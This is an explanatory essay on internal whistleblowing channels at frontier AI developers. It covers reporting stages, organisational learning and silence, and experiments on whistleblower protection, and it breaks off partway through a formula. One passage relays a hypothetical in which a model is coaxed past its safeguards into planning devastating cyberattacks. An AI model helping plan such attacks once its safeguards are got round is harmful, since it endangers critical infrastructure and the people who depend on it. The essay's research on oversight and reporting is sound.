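# Internal whistleblowing channels at AI developers: how organisations learn from reports, and whether the channels work

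## What reporting channels are and what learning from a report means

An internal whistleblowing channel is a way for people who work for an organisation to report wrongdoing or danger to someone inside it who may be able to act, for example through a manager, compliance team, hotline or board committee. Most frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, ask their employees to try such a channel before going to a regulator or a journalist. These channels matter because, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks.

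Suppose an engineer at one of these companies finds that the company released a model to customers without a safety test that its own rules require before launch. What happens to that information depends on a series of decisions by her and the company, and it can get lost at any step.

### The stages of a report

The employee first has to be sure that the rule covered this model and that no other team ran the test under a different name. Such rules can be hard to interpret. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. The company's safety framework (its published rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models) seemed to require them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate on their own for long periods,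 which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". An employee who had spotted the missing safeguards would have had to work out whether the requirement applied before knowing whether there was anything to report.

Next she decides whether to speak. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which gave this field its usual definition of whistleblowing, cites a 1981 survey of US federal employees. About 80 percent of respondents put the chance that a report would achieve something among their two most important considerations, while about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. Retaliation means adverse treatment of a person because they reported, from dismissal to quiet exclusion. These are the stated motives of civil servants 45 years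 ago, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but they suggest that potential reporters want more than safety from punishment.

Then she chooses a recipient. Her manager is the obvious choice, unless the manager is the person who skipped the test. Companies set up dedicated channels for such cases. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a review from the anti-corruption research centre U4, lists the usual forms: a helpline, an email address, a web platform, a physical letter box, and a meeting with a designated person. Most whistleblowers report internally first, according to the campaign group Transparency International. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to encourage this, provided that the organisation can deal with the breach effectively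 and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation.

The engineer also chooses how much of her identity to reveal. In a confidential report, the recipient knows who she is but does not pass on her name, while in an anonymous report even the recipient does not know. Confidentiality therefore depends on trusting the recipient. Anonymity is supposed to remove that need, but it often fails to. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, gives as a bad example a whistleblower phone line that leads to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and may prefer to keep the matter quiet. His good example is a system that sends an anonymous concern simultaneously to every director and to technically competent officials outside the company. Even that might not hide the engineer's identity if only four people had access to the test records. Anonymity also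 has a drawback, since it may affect how credible the recipient finds the report, as Near and Miceli note.

At intake, someone records the report and sends it to the people who should deal with it. Many organisations also have a system for workplace grievances, and U4 observes that it overlaps with the whistleblowing channel. Harassment, for instance, can go through either. If the engineer writes that her team skipped a test and that her manager shouted at her for asking about it, her message could easily go to human resources, who would look into the shouting but not the skipped test.

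Assessing a report means establishing what happened and judging whether it matters. An investigator can establish from the logs whether anyone ran the test. Whether the omission matters is a technical question, and the people best able to answer it may belong to the team that wanted to launch. Someone with authority over the product then has to decide whether to withdraw the model, run the test late or leave things as they are. The reporter and the company can disagree at this stage even when nobody disputes the facts. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing and were told that the tests had to move quickly to keep the release on time.

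The organisation should then give the reporter feedback. In the EU, organisations have three months to follow up after an initial seven-day period, according to a summary by the European Parliament. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give safety staff who use the internal process a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. An anonymous reporter can receive these updates only if the channel allows two-way communication.

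Near and Miceli reduce all this to four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and whether to report it, and the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle can repeat, as when an employee who gets no suitable response internally goes to the press, or reports the retaliation as a new wrong. The four decisions describe a conflict very well, but none concerns how the organisation will work afterwards, which is arguably the most important decision for a company that let a safety test go missing.

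### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act. The engineer qualifies, and would even if checking tests were her job, because the definition includes auditors and others whose role requires them to report. The Midas Project doesn't qualify because its members never worked for OpenAI. Some earlier scholars applied the word only to people who took their complaint outside the organisation. Near and Miceli sensibly included internal reports, because researchers need to study both kinds to find out whether they differ.

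Everyday disagreement falls outside the definition. If the engineer argues in a design meeting that the company should replace the test with a better one, she is questioning a choice that the company has the authority to make, and Near and Miceli treat such suggestions as a different form of dissent. The boundary is not firm, because they also hold that whether a practice is illegitimate depends on who is judging it. A colleague who thinks the weak test exposes the public to serious harm may believe that no company is entitled to make that choice.

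Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders without permission, whether or not the information concerns wrongdoing. An employee who gives a reporter evidence of a concealed danger is both leaking and whistleblowing. Saunders describes an abuse of official channels in which an employee fills in a whistleblower form with trade secrets unrelated to any concern, hoping they will get out.

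Companies have a duty to report incidents. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The skipped test doesn't count because no such event has happened yet, but a whistleblower can already report it.

### Misconduct reports and safety concerns

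The engineer's report is a misconduct report because somebody broke a company rule. If the team had run the test and the model had passed, but she believed the test could not detect the danger it was meant to detect, she would be raising a safety concern instead. A safety concern is a report that a model, product or decision may cause harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Saunders calls this a "risk-related concern", which he defines as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could in the future.

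A recipient has to handle misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. Records or witnesses can usually settle a misconduct report because it is about something that has already happened, whereas a safety concern is a claim about the future, and competent people may still disagree about it after seeing all the evidence. Whistleblower law has mostly developed around misconduct reports. The European Union's 2019 directive covers "reasonable suspicions", so a reporter need not be certain, but the suspicion has to concern a breach, meaning an act that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules.

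In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former staff of AI companies objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which it would be highly uncertain whether the company had done anything illegal. A routine evaluation shows that a new model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks after some coaxing past its safeguards. The company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, publicly misdescribes the test results, and releases the model.

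Even skipping the test might once have been legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same case, a release that ignores the company's own safety protocol, as its example of conduct that is risky and against policy yet possibly lawful. California has since passed SB 53, under which a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework requires the test, the engineer is now reporting a breach of state law.

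SB 53 gives less protection to her other complaint, that the test cannot detect the danger. It protects safety staff who report a danger without alleging a violation, but the danger must be "specific and substantial" and must stem from a catastrophic risk. The statute sets that threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical do tens of millions of dollars' worth of damage, but they also cripple critical infrastructure, and lawyers could argue over whether that reaches the threshold. Staff can think a model is too dangerous to release without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, and such concerns are common at present. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies worry about models that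 have not been released.

### Rerunning the test, or asking why the launch went ahead

Suppose the company accepts the engineer's report. It can run the missing test, fix any problems it finds, and go on launching models as before. Or it can ask how a launch went ahead without a required test. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two theorists of organisational learning, drew this distinction for individuals in 1974 and applied it to organisations in 1978, in a passage that the online profile *Chris Argyris* reproduces. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error but keeps its present policies and objectives, while in double-loop learning it also corrects its norms, policies and objectives. They compare single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heat on when the room gets too cold. Argyris (1982) adds, in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, that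 a thermostat that could question whether 68 degrees was the right setting would be capable of double-loop learning.

The engineer's company might discover that its release checklist never included the test, which is easy to fix. Or it might discover that the test was on the checklist, but a launch manager under orders to beat a competitor's release date had the power to waive it. Fixing that would mean questioning a goal set by senior people, which Argyris thought organisations were bad at doing. He argued that errors generally get corrected when nobody has to re-examine the objectives or doubt anyone's competence or loyalty, and that correction is much harder when a person or department will get into trouble.

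He gives the example of a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would cure the problem. A year after both were in place, some errors had disappeared, but the new system made the more difficult ones harder to see. An AI developer that responds to a skipped test by adding a signature box to the launch form runs a similar risk, since the next manager in a hurry can sign it without running the test. The newspaper is only one case, and the consultant who describes it had doubted the remedy from the start. According to the profile of Argyris, he and his associates also did the great majority of the research on his models of how people reason at work. The distinction between the two loops is useful without that research, but it is much less certain how rarely organisations manage the second.

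Nor is the double loop always the better response. If the test went missing because a server crashed, rerunning it and fixing the server may be all that the case deserves. And a company can revise its rules in either direction. It might conclude that the test was never worth the delay and strike it from the framework, which on Argyris and Schön's definition is also double-loop learning. (Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a material change of that kind within 30 days, with a justification.)

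Any lesson from a report has to remain in the organisation after the people who drew it leave. Argyris and Schön held that a discovery must enter the organisation's memory, in the shared descriptions of how things work that members consult. Otherwise, "the individual will have learned but the organization will not have done so". If a launch manager only privately resolves never to waive the test again, the organisation won't retain that lesson when the manager leaves.

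### Five senses in which a channel can work

To ask whether internal channels work is to ask at least five things, and the engineer's case gives a different test for each.

| The channel works in that... | In the engineer's case | What a researcher could count |
|---|---|---|
| people use it | she reports the skipped test | reports per 100 employees; staff who know the channel exists |
| it detects real problems | her report is true and the omission mattered | share of reports that investigators confirm |
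| the company corrects the problem | someone runs the test and acts on the result | case outcomes; time taken |
| reporters come to no harm | she keeps her job, her projects and her standing | retaliation complaints; surveys of past reporters |
| practice changes | the next model cannot launch without the test | revised procedures; whether the fault recurs |

A channel can succeed in one sense and fail in the others. The company could run the test but then move the engineer to a project nobody wants, which would correct the problem but teach her colleagues to keep quiet. It could also thank and protect her but leave the problem uncorrected. The number of reports is especially hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that employees trust the channel more or that there is more to report.

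Specialists tend to recommend measures that an organisation can easily record. U4 cites a list that includes the number of cases, their outcomes, the time they take and staff awareness of the channel. Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust*, which introduces a tool for monitoring such systems, gives the examples of the number and type of reports, users' trust, incidents of retaliation and resourcing. Researchers also tend to use easily recorded measures, and a typical study covers only one or two of the five. Hotline records show how many people reported and how often investigators agreed with them, while surveys show who says they would report or says they suffered for it. To learn whether practice changed, a researcher would have to compare the launch procedure before the report with the one after it, and companies have little reason to publish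 either.

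## Why organisations fail to hear or learn from reports

The engineer who found the skipped test could also resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a deteriorating organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Both can show managers that something is wrong, but a resignation seldom shows them what to fix. Hirschman assumed that much decline can be repaired and that managers will act once enough people leave or complain.

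Leaving and complaining can interfere with each other. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and they would have complained loudest. Hirschman saw this happen to Nigeria's railways, whose most demanding customers switched to trucks. The lost fares did not alarm the railways' managers, who could fall back on public money, and the customers who might have forced a change no longer cared. In his scheme, loyalty keeps people in place long enough to try complaining. It works best if they could still leave, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose.

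An engineer with an offer from a rival AI company can leave instead of reporting a problem, much as a Nigerian merchant with access to a truck could stop using the railway instead of complaining about it. If she leaves, her employer loses the person most likely to object the next time a test is skipped, and a company with plenty of money and applicants may hardly notice. Fewer reports after a wave of resignations would then be a bad sign, because the people most likely to report problems may have left.

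Public Books' *Listen Closely* observes that Hirschman assumed governments and firms would heed what they heard. His theory therefore does little to explain why managers receive a clear complaint and do nothing. Leaving also does not necessarily end a complaint. Former employees were among the signatories of the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so they took their complaint outside the company after leaving.

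### Why staff stay and say nothing

Many people neither leave nor complain. In *Organizational silence*, the management scholars Morrison and Milliken (2000) asked why most employees in an organisation might withhold information about the same problems at the same time. They begin with top managers, who often fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many managers also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are self-interested, that senior people know best, and that disagreement is unhealthy.

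Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves and seldom ask for opinions. When someone objects to a plan, they attribute the objection to self-interest or a failure to understand. Employees discuss these reactions with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Some become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account of the theory, points out that managers may also take the silence for agreement.

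Their supporting figures are suggestive at best. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In the scholars' own interviews with employed MBA students, 85 percent had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. But almost anyone with a few years' experience could recall one such occasion, and the figure doesn't show whether managers' beliefs were the cause.

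Employees may stay silent even when their managers are reasonable, so managers may not always be to blame. Morrison and Milliken themselves point out that employees work from second-hand and incomplete information, and can exaggerate the risk of speaking up. If someone dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may assume the dissent was the reason, whether or not it was. Staff can also see management ignore a few suggestions and infer that it ignores all of them. To correct these beliefs, a company would need to show staff what happened to earlier reports, which is difficult when those reports are confidential.

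Morrison and Milliken expect employees to stay silent more often in organisations with a long-serving top team, many layers of hierarchy and tight cost control, and in fiercely competitive industries where resources are shrinking. Frontier AI developers compete fiercely, but many are young and their resources have been growing, so the theory doesn't clearly predict how silent their employees will be.

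A new hotline will not by itself change the minds of staff who already believe that reporting is futile. *The Whistleblowing Paradox*, by Ames and Jamal, gives an illustrative example of a financial firm that has run an anonymous reporting system for eighteen months, with several channels and the support of its executives. Hardly anyone uses it, and an internal audit has just found several instances of misconduct that nobody reported. The most important detail is that the firm learned from the audit, rather than the hotline, that misconduct was going unreported.

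### Causes that nobody can discuss

A report that is sent can still lose its meaning on its way up the organisation. Argyris, the theorist of single-loop and double-loop learning, studied how this happens among people who mean well. *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (Argyris, 1982) describes a seminar exercise in which fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation read what an executive, Y, had said to an older colleague, X, about X's poor performance. The officers criticised Y as blunt and controlling, and then each wrote out the conversation they would have with Y about how he had spoken to X.

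Five officers told Y more or less directly that he had failed. The other ten asked questions to lead him to see his mistakes, without stating their own view. In Argyris's reading, both groups controlled the conversation and judged Y without testing their judgement, which is what they had told Y not to do with X. When Argyris pointed out the inconsistency, one officer replied that none of them would actually say to Y what they had written down. Argyris reports the same results from 27 groups, with just under 1,000 participants.

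He concluded that people handle threatening information by trying, without noticing, to stay in control and avoid upsetting anyone. These ways of interacting, which protect people from threat or embarrassment, are called defensive routines. The Systems Thinker's *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning* describes a company where managers blamed a budget when they refused someone a pay rise. The chief executive told staff that no such budget existed, and may have believed it, although in practice there was one. Each manager had a sensible reason to avoid an awkward conversation, but together they kept the company from examining how it set pay.

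The routine is hard to remove because mentioning it is also embarrassing. Argyris says the protective games become undiscussable, and so does the fact that nobody can discuss them. At one organisation, managers at every level "rounded out" the sentences in their reports to avoid upsetting their superiors too much and to cover themselves. The result was a multimillion-dollar error that closed major facilities. Lower-level managers had known about the error for several years.

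The engineer's report might say that a launch manager waived the test to beat a competitor. The investigator's summary might call this a gap in the launch process, and the board might read that the company had closed one process-related case. Although no one has lied, the board can no longer see the manager's decision to waive the test, which it would need to question. Abstract summaries are partly unavoidable. Argyris notes that senior managers need figures they can compare across many settings, and such figures record results but not the processes that produced them.

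Asking staff for more criticism does not necessarily help either. *Good Communication That Blocks Learning* (Argyris, 1994) argues that surveys and focus groups gather simple information but encourage employees to see their role as criticising management, without prompting them to examine their own part in the problem. A reporting form has the same limitation if an engineer must state who skipped a test but not why her team took three weeks to mention it.

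Argyris's theory is hard to refute because it can fit any transcript, as he comes close to admitting. He invites readers to analyse a difficult conversation of their own and tells them it doesn't matter how accurately they remember it, because if his theory is correct they can write only what fits it. The seminar exercise also depended heavily on his interpretation of how Y would have felt, and criticising a stranger's script is quite different from investigating a dangerous product. The rounded-out reports are better evidence that softening happens, although one case cannot show how common it is.

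Threatening errors usually go uncorrected, but Argyris expects an organisation to correct one when hiding it would be even more threatening. This part of the theory is easier to test. If it is right, whether a company acts on the engineer's report will depend partly on how likely outsiders are to find out about the error.

### Too few events to learn from

Even a company that discusses the skipped test frankly may not know what to conclude from it. Suppose it has skipped the test before twelve launches and none caused harm. If every launch carried an independent one-in-ten chance of serious harm, the probability of twelve launches without serious harm would be 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. The company could therefore have a clean record while taking a risk that few people would accept.

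*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) identifies two ways organisations cope with having few events to learn from. One is to experience the rare event more richly, by collecting more detail and more interpretations of it. The engineer's company could reconstruct who knew about the missing test, what they believed at the time, and which other checks they had thought about dropping. The other is to simulate experience, by studying near misses or working out what might have happened. The company could ask what customers could have done with the model if it had a serious flaw that the test would have exposed.

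Both methods leave a great deal to judgement. March and colleagues therefore assess an interpretation by whether the organisation's members can agree on it and whether it is correct. Members can easily agree on a false interpretation. A near miss is especially hard to interpret because it is evidence both that the danger was real and that the organisation avoided it. The launch manager will probably prefer the second reading, which the first twelve launches seem to support. March later wrote, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, that weak signals, noise and small samples make an organisation's experience likely to differ considerably from the underlying reality.

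Airlines learn selectively from near misses, even though they have far more of them to study than AI developers do. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes research by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who found that airlines learned from near misses mainly when these were of a type already known to cause accidents. This is discouraging for AI safety concerns, because many of them are about harms that have not happened yet.

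Even when reports provide enough data, the lesson may not reach the people who can act on it. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, recounts how pilots told a confidential US reporting system that they had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The system's analysts noticed the pattern, but their data did not reach the right decision makers at the aviation regulator, which took no corrective action until several accidents had occurred.

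Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) argues that organisations don't have to wait for unwanted events to learn. Ordinary operations happen constantly, and an organisation that watches them can notice slow changes before anything goes wrong. An AI developer could examine every launch, including the uneventful ones, and might find that the time allowed for testing had halved over two years, even though no single launch had given anyone a reason to file a report. Routine observation would show only how the company's practice had changed, and the company would have to judge separately how much danger the change had added.

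### Forty reports or four

If information fails to arrive for so many reasons, the obvious measure of a channel is how much does arrive. But the number of reports depends on three things at once:

reports = problems × share noticed × share of noticed problems reported

Suppose two firms have 100 problems each, and staff at both notice 80 of them, with one person noticing each problem. At the first firm, half of the people who notice a problem report it, so the firm receives 40 reports. At the second, only one in twenty does, so it receives 4 reports and 76 noticed problems go unreported. The firms have the same number of problems, but a director who looked only at the number of reports might think the first had ten times as many.

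The total number of reports can also mislead a firm that compares itself with its own past. If the second firm halves its problems to 50, staff still notice 80 percent of them, and a quarter of those who notice now speak up, it will receive 10 reports instead of 4, even though it has become safer. The same ambiguity arose in hospital studies of medical errors. Tamuz makes a similar point about voluntary reporting in aviation, where changes in the number of reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. She also notes that organisations often use the same information to discipline people and to identify hazards, which discourages disclosure. A firm that starts punishing the people named in reports could therefore receive fewer reports without having fixed any problems.

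Morrison and Milliken's theory implies that extra witnesses to a problem raise the chance of a report by less than they would if each person decided independently. If five people each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of reporting the problem, the chance of at least one report would be about 23 percent. Under the theory, however, the five have heard the same stories about what happens to people who complain, so if one stays quiet, the others probably will too.

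Interpreting a total requires measuring at least part of the equation in another way. An audit can find problems whether or not anyone reported them. An anonymous survey can ask staff what they noticed and whether they told anyone. Auditors miss things and survey respondents may misremember, but without some such check, 4 reports could come from a firm with few problems or from one where staff are afraid to report them. The equation also leaves out mistaken reports and multiple reports about the same problem, both of which raise the total.

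### Learning or containment

All the theories so far treat a channel that produces no change as a failure. Some critics think internal channels exist mainly to contain complaints, protect the company legally and delay outside scrutiny, so a channel that produces no change may be doing what the company wants.

The case for learning through internal channels is that employees know the details and the company can act quickly. An engineer can point to the missing log entry and the person who approved the launch, which an outsider might need months to find out. Her company can stop the rollout the same afternoon, and it has a selfish reason to do so, since it will pay for much of the damage if the model fails. Some concerns are also mistaken, and a colleague with the right data can settle those without a public accusation.

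A company can use its reporting channel to contain legal risk rather than learn from reports, even if nobody involved has bad intentions. A report gives the company early warning of a possible lawsuit. Its lawyers can direct the investigation and may be able to keep the findings confidential, while the employee waits for an answer instead of calling a regulator. Having a channel can also help the company in court. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. A legal department could therefore do its job well without changing how anyone builds a product. *A Right to Warn* makes a related complaint, that confidentiality agreements barred its signatories from raising concerns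 except with the companies that might be failing to address them.

Ames and Jamal cite research by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch linking active internal reporting systems to fewer government fines and lawsuits. This link does not show whether organisations learn from reports, because a company could face fewer lawsuits either by fixing its problems early or by keeping complaints internal.

A better check is to compare how a company treats two reports that describe similar danger but create different legal exposure. The engineer's two possible complaints nearly fit this description, because a skipped test is much more likely than a weak one to bring a penalty under SB 53, even if the weak test matters more for safety. A company that uses its channel to learn would investigate both with similar seriousness, while one that is mainly limiting its liability would run the missing test and leave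 the other complaint unresolved.

The timing of corrections also helps to show whether a company is trying to contain reports. Containment is a poor explanation if corrections regularly follow soon after an internal report, before any outsider knows about it, but a good one if they come only after the reporter contacts a journalist or a regulator. Argyris's account of threatening errors suggests we should expect the second pattern, because outside attention makes hiding an error riskier. The same company may show both patterns if its engineers want to understand a fault and its lawyers want to limit who hears about it.

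### What the evidence could test

Experiments can test some of these predictions by separating fear of retaliation from the belief that reporting is futile. Researchers can tell one group that the recipient usually acts on reports and another that the recipient usually ignores them, while keeping the risk of retaliation the same. If Morrison and Milliken are right, the second group should report less. Surveys can show whether technology workers expect reporting to be dangerous or useless, and comparing their answers with the experience of people who did report would help to show how much the workers exaggerate.

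A firm may receive many reports because it has many problems or because its employees are willing to speak up. Large sets of hotline records can help distinguish these explanations. Firms with more reports should also have more trouble by other measures if the differences between firms mostly reflect how many problems they have, but this relationship should weaken or reverse if they mostly reflect willingness to speak. Reporting systems in aviation, medicine and nuclear power can show whether protection from discipline brings in more reports, and whether those reports change practice before an accident happens.

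Defensive routines and containment barely show up in such totals, so the best evidence on them comes from individual cases with emails, testimony or dated decisions. These cases are a skewed sample, because the public rarely hears about a concern that a company resolved quietly and well. They can show that a company acted only after a leak, but not how often companies do so. Hirschman's prediction about resignations is even harder to check, because a researcher would need to match departures with earlier internal complaints, and usually only the company holds both records.

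## Experiments on who reports and which protections help

Researchers who stage a problem in an experiment know who saw it, so they can count the people who didn't report it, which nobody can do in most workplaces. They can also change one feature of a channel at a time, such as protection from dismissal, and see how reporting changes. Their participants are usually students with little at stake, so the results are better at showing whether a factor makes reporting more or less likely than how much it would affect an engineer with a career to lose.

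### What people say they would do

In an experiment published in 2012, a stern, formally dressed researcher at VU University Amsterdam met 149 students one at a time. He said that in his earlier study of sensory deprivation, six people in Rome had spent time unable to see or hear anything, that all of them had panicked, and that he had ignored two who asked to stop. He wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading fellow students to take part, without mentioning the harm. The room where they wrote it had a mailbox and forms from a university research committee. A student could report the study anonymously by ticking a box on a form and posting it.

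The sensory deprivation study was fictitious, but the students believed it was real. About 77 percent of them wrote the message, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the researcher. The experimenters also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Fewer than 4 percent expected to write the message, and about 65 percent expected to report the study. They predicted that 37 percent of students at their university would report it.

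Nine of the 14 students who reported had first written the message, as the man in charge wanted, and then told the committee about him in secret. An organisation that looked only for open objections would have missed these nine, although 14 people are too few to show how common this pattern is.

The 9 percent probably reflects more than courage. The researcher had mentioned that the committee was already reviewing his study, so a student could reasonably have assumed that it knew about the risks. Those who refused tended to lose interest in their surroundings afterwards and may never have looked at the forms, whereas the students who only made predictions had the whole situation set out for them. But the task was much easier than reporting an employer, since it took one tick, nobody would know, and no job depended on it.

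Two of the experimenters later ran a similar test on 600 students in Palermo, this time measuring only whether people refused (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017, *On the dynamics of disobedience*). When participants were alone with the researcher, 21 percent refused, although 86 percent of those who only read about the situation said they would. When two actors posing as students objected and refused in front of the participant, 76 percent refused. When the researcher only mentioned that some earlier students had refused, 26 percent did, which is not reliably different from the 21 percent who refused without hearing this.

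Watching someone object therefore had a large effect, while hearing about it had little or none. Some of the 76 percent were probably giving in to the two actors, much as they would otherwise have given in to the researcher. One said they would have written the message "if the girls had not opposed". The result fits Morrison and Milliken's view that employees take their cue from one another, and suggests that a company newsletter about past whistleblowers would have less effect than one colleague speaking up in a meeting.

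Neither experiment found a type of person who could be relied on to object. In Amsterdam, standard personality tests did not distinguish students who complied from those who refused or reported, but only 35 students were in the second group, too few to detect anything but a large difference. In Palermo, students with more authoritarian attitudes refused less often. Each extra point on the attitude scale lowered the odds of refusing by about 4 percent, a small effect compared with that of the two actors.

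### Protected reporters and sceptical recipients

Most employees have more to fear than the Amsterdam students did. The usual legal remedy is to ban employers from dismissing people for reporting. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) built a mathematical model of this remedy and tested the model on 648 people, nearly all students in Hamburg.

Participants played in groups of four, for money, over 30 rounds. In each round an employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the expense of a bystander. An employee saw what the employer had done and chose whether to report it to a prosecutor. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had reported, then chose whether to pay for an investigation, which always uncovered the truth. An employer caught breaking the rule paid a fine of 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee and hire a replacement.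 About half the employees produced less than a replacement would, so their employers had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they had reported.

The model also assumes two motives that the points do not capture. Employees feel bad about undetected wrongdoing, and employers dislike keeping someone who reported them. Without protection, a productive employee reports only if her conscience outweighs the risk to her job. If reporting makes dismissal impossible, the model predicts that she will report every violation. It also predicts that an unproductive employee will report even if the employer did nothing wrong, because that is the only way to keep the job. Because the model assumes that prosecutors still investigate every report, it predicts that they will catch more violations and that employers will commit fewer.

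| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that productive employees reported | 64% | 89% |
| Violations that unproductive employees reported | 76% | 97% |
| False reports by productive employees whose employer had done nothing wrong | 14% | 38% |
| False reports by unproductive employees whose employer had done nothing wrong | 23% | 81% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
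| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Violations that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

Employees behaved much as the model predicted, but prosecutors did not. Once employees had protection, prosecutors investigated far fewer reports. This cancelled the benefit of the extra reports, and employers broke the rule about as often as before.

The prosecutors' caution makes some sense given their payoffs. Investigating a true report left a prosecutor 10 points better off than ignoring it, while investigating a false one left them 20 points worse off. On points alone, an investigation was worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. Without protection, 71 percent were true, just above that threshold, but with protection only 58 percent were. Protection therefore made an honest employee's job safer but made it less likely that a prosecutor would investigate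 her report.

False reports only partly explain the prosecutors' reluctance. Mechtenberg and colleagues ran two further versions of the game. In one, employees gained protection if the prosecutor investigated their report. In the other, they gained it only if the investigation also confirmed a violation. The second rule cut false reports by unproductive employees from 72 to 19 percent without reducing true ones, and the share of reports that were true rose from 54 to 76 percent. Yet prosecutors investigated 79 percent of reports in both versions. They were less willing to act on these accurate reports than prosecutors in the original game were to act on less accurate reports from unprotected employees. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that people may underrate reports simply because protection exists. If so, protection can make a reporter less credible even when few of her colleagues abuse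 it.

Companies should not limit protection to people whose reports turn out to be right. In the game, an investigation settles the matter at once, but real reporters can wait years. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer and lost in several national courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour. Requiring proof would be even harsher on people who raise safety concerns, since they may never get it unless the harm occurs.

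The game also offers a little evidence on whether people keep quiet from fear or because they think reporting is futile. Employers who were free to retaliate dismissed 30 percent of the productive employees who reported, even though each replacement earned the employer 10 points less. They dismissed almost none of the productive employees who stayed silent. When protection removed the risk of dismissal, productive employees reported more violations, even though prosecutors ignored more of their reports. Fear therefore mattered more than futility in the game. But protected employees lost nothing when their reports were ignored, whereas reporting would take real employees time and might damage their relations with colleagues.

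How many false reports protection attracts depends heavily on the game's payoffs. Unproductive employees could keep their wage by lying, at no cost, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces. When they lowered the value of replacements so that employers had no financial reason to dismiss anyone, prosecutors still investigated a smaller share of reports from protected employees (65 percent) than from unprotected ones (94 percent). But unlike before, protection deterred some employers. Those with unproductive employees broke the rule in 32 percent of rounds with protection and 50 percent without it.

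In all versions, the prosecutor was an outsider, whereas the recipient of an internal report works for the employer and may have reasons besides a limited budget not to pursue it.

### How a false "yes" can protect a true one

A ban on dismissal helps only after the employer has worked out who reported, and it doesn't prevent less visible kinds of retaliation. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) examines how a wrongdoer learns that someone has reported him. If investigations always follow reports and never happen otherwise, an investigation reveals that someone reported. A manager whose misconduct only one subordinate has seen can threaten to punish her if an investigation starts, and he will know when to carry out the threat. In the model, the organisation does better by weakening the link between reports and investigations, so that an investigation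 no longer proves that anyone reported.

Deniable reporting applies the same idea to employees' answers. A computer asks every employee a yes-or-no question, such as whether their manager has threatened them. It records every "yes" unchanged but randomly changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes". If the records leak, nobody can tell from a recorded "yes" whether the employee actually answered "yes".

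The organisation can still work out how many people said "yes". Call the true share t, the flip rate g and the share of recorded "yes" answers y. The recorded answers consist of the true ones plus the flipped ones:

y = t + (1 − t)g, which gives t = (y − g)/(1 − g)

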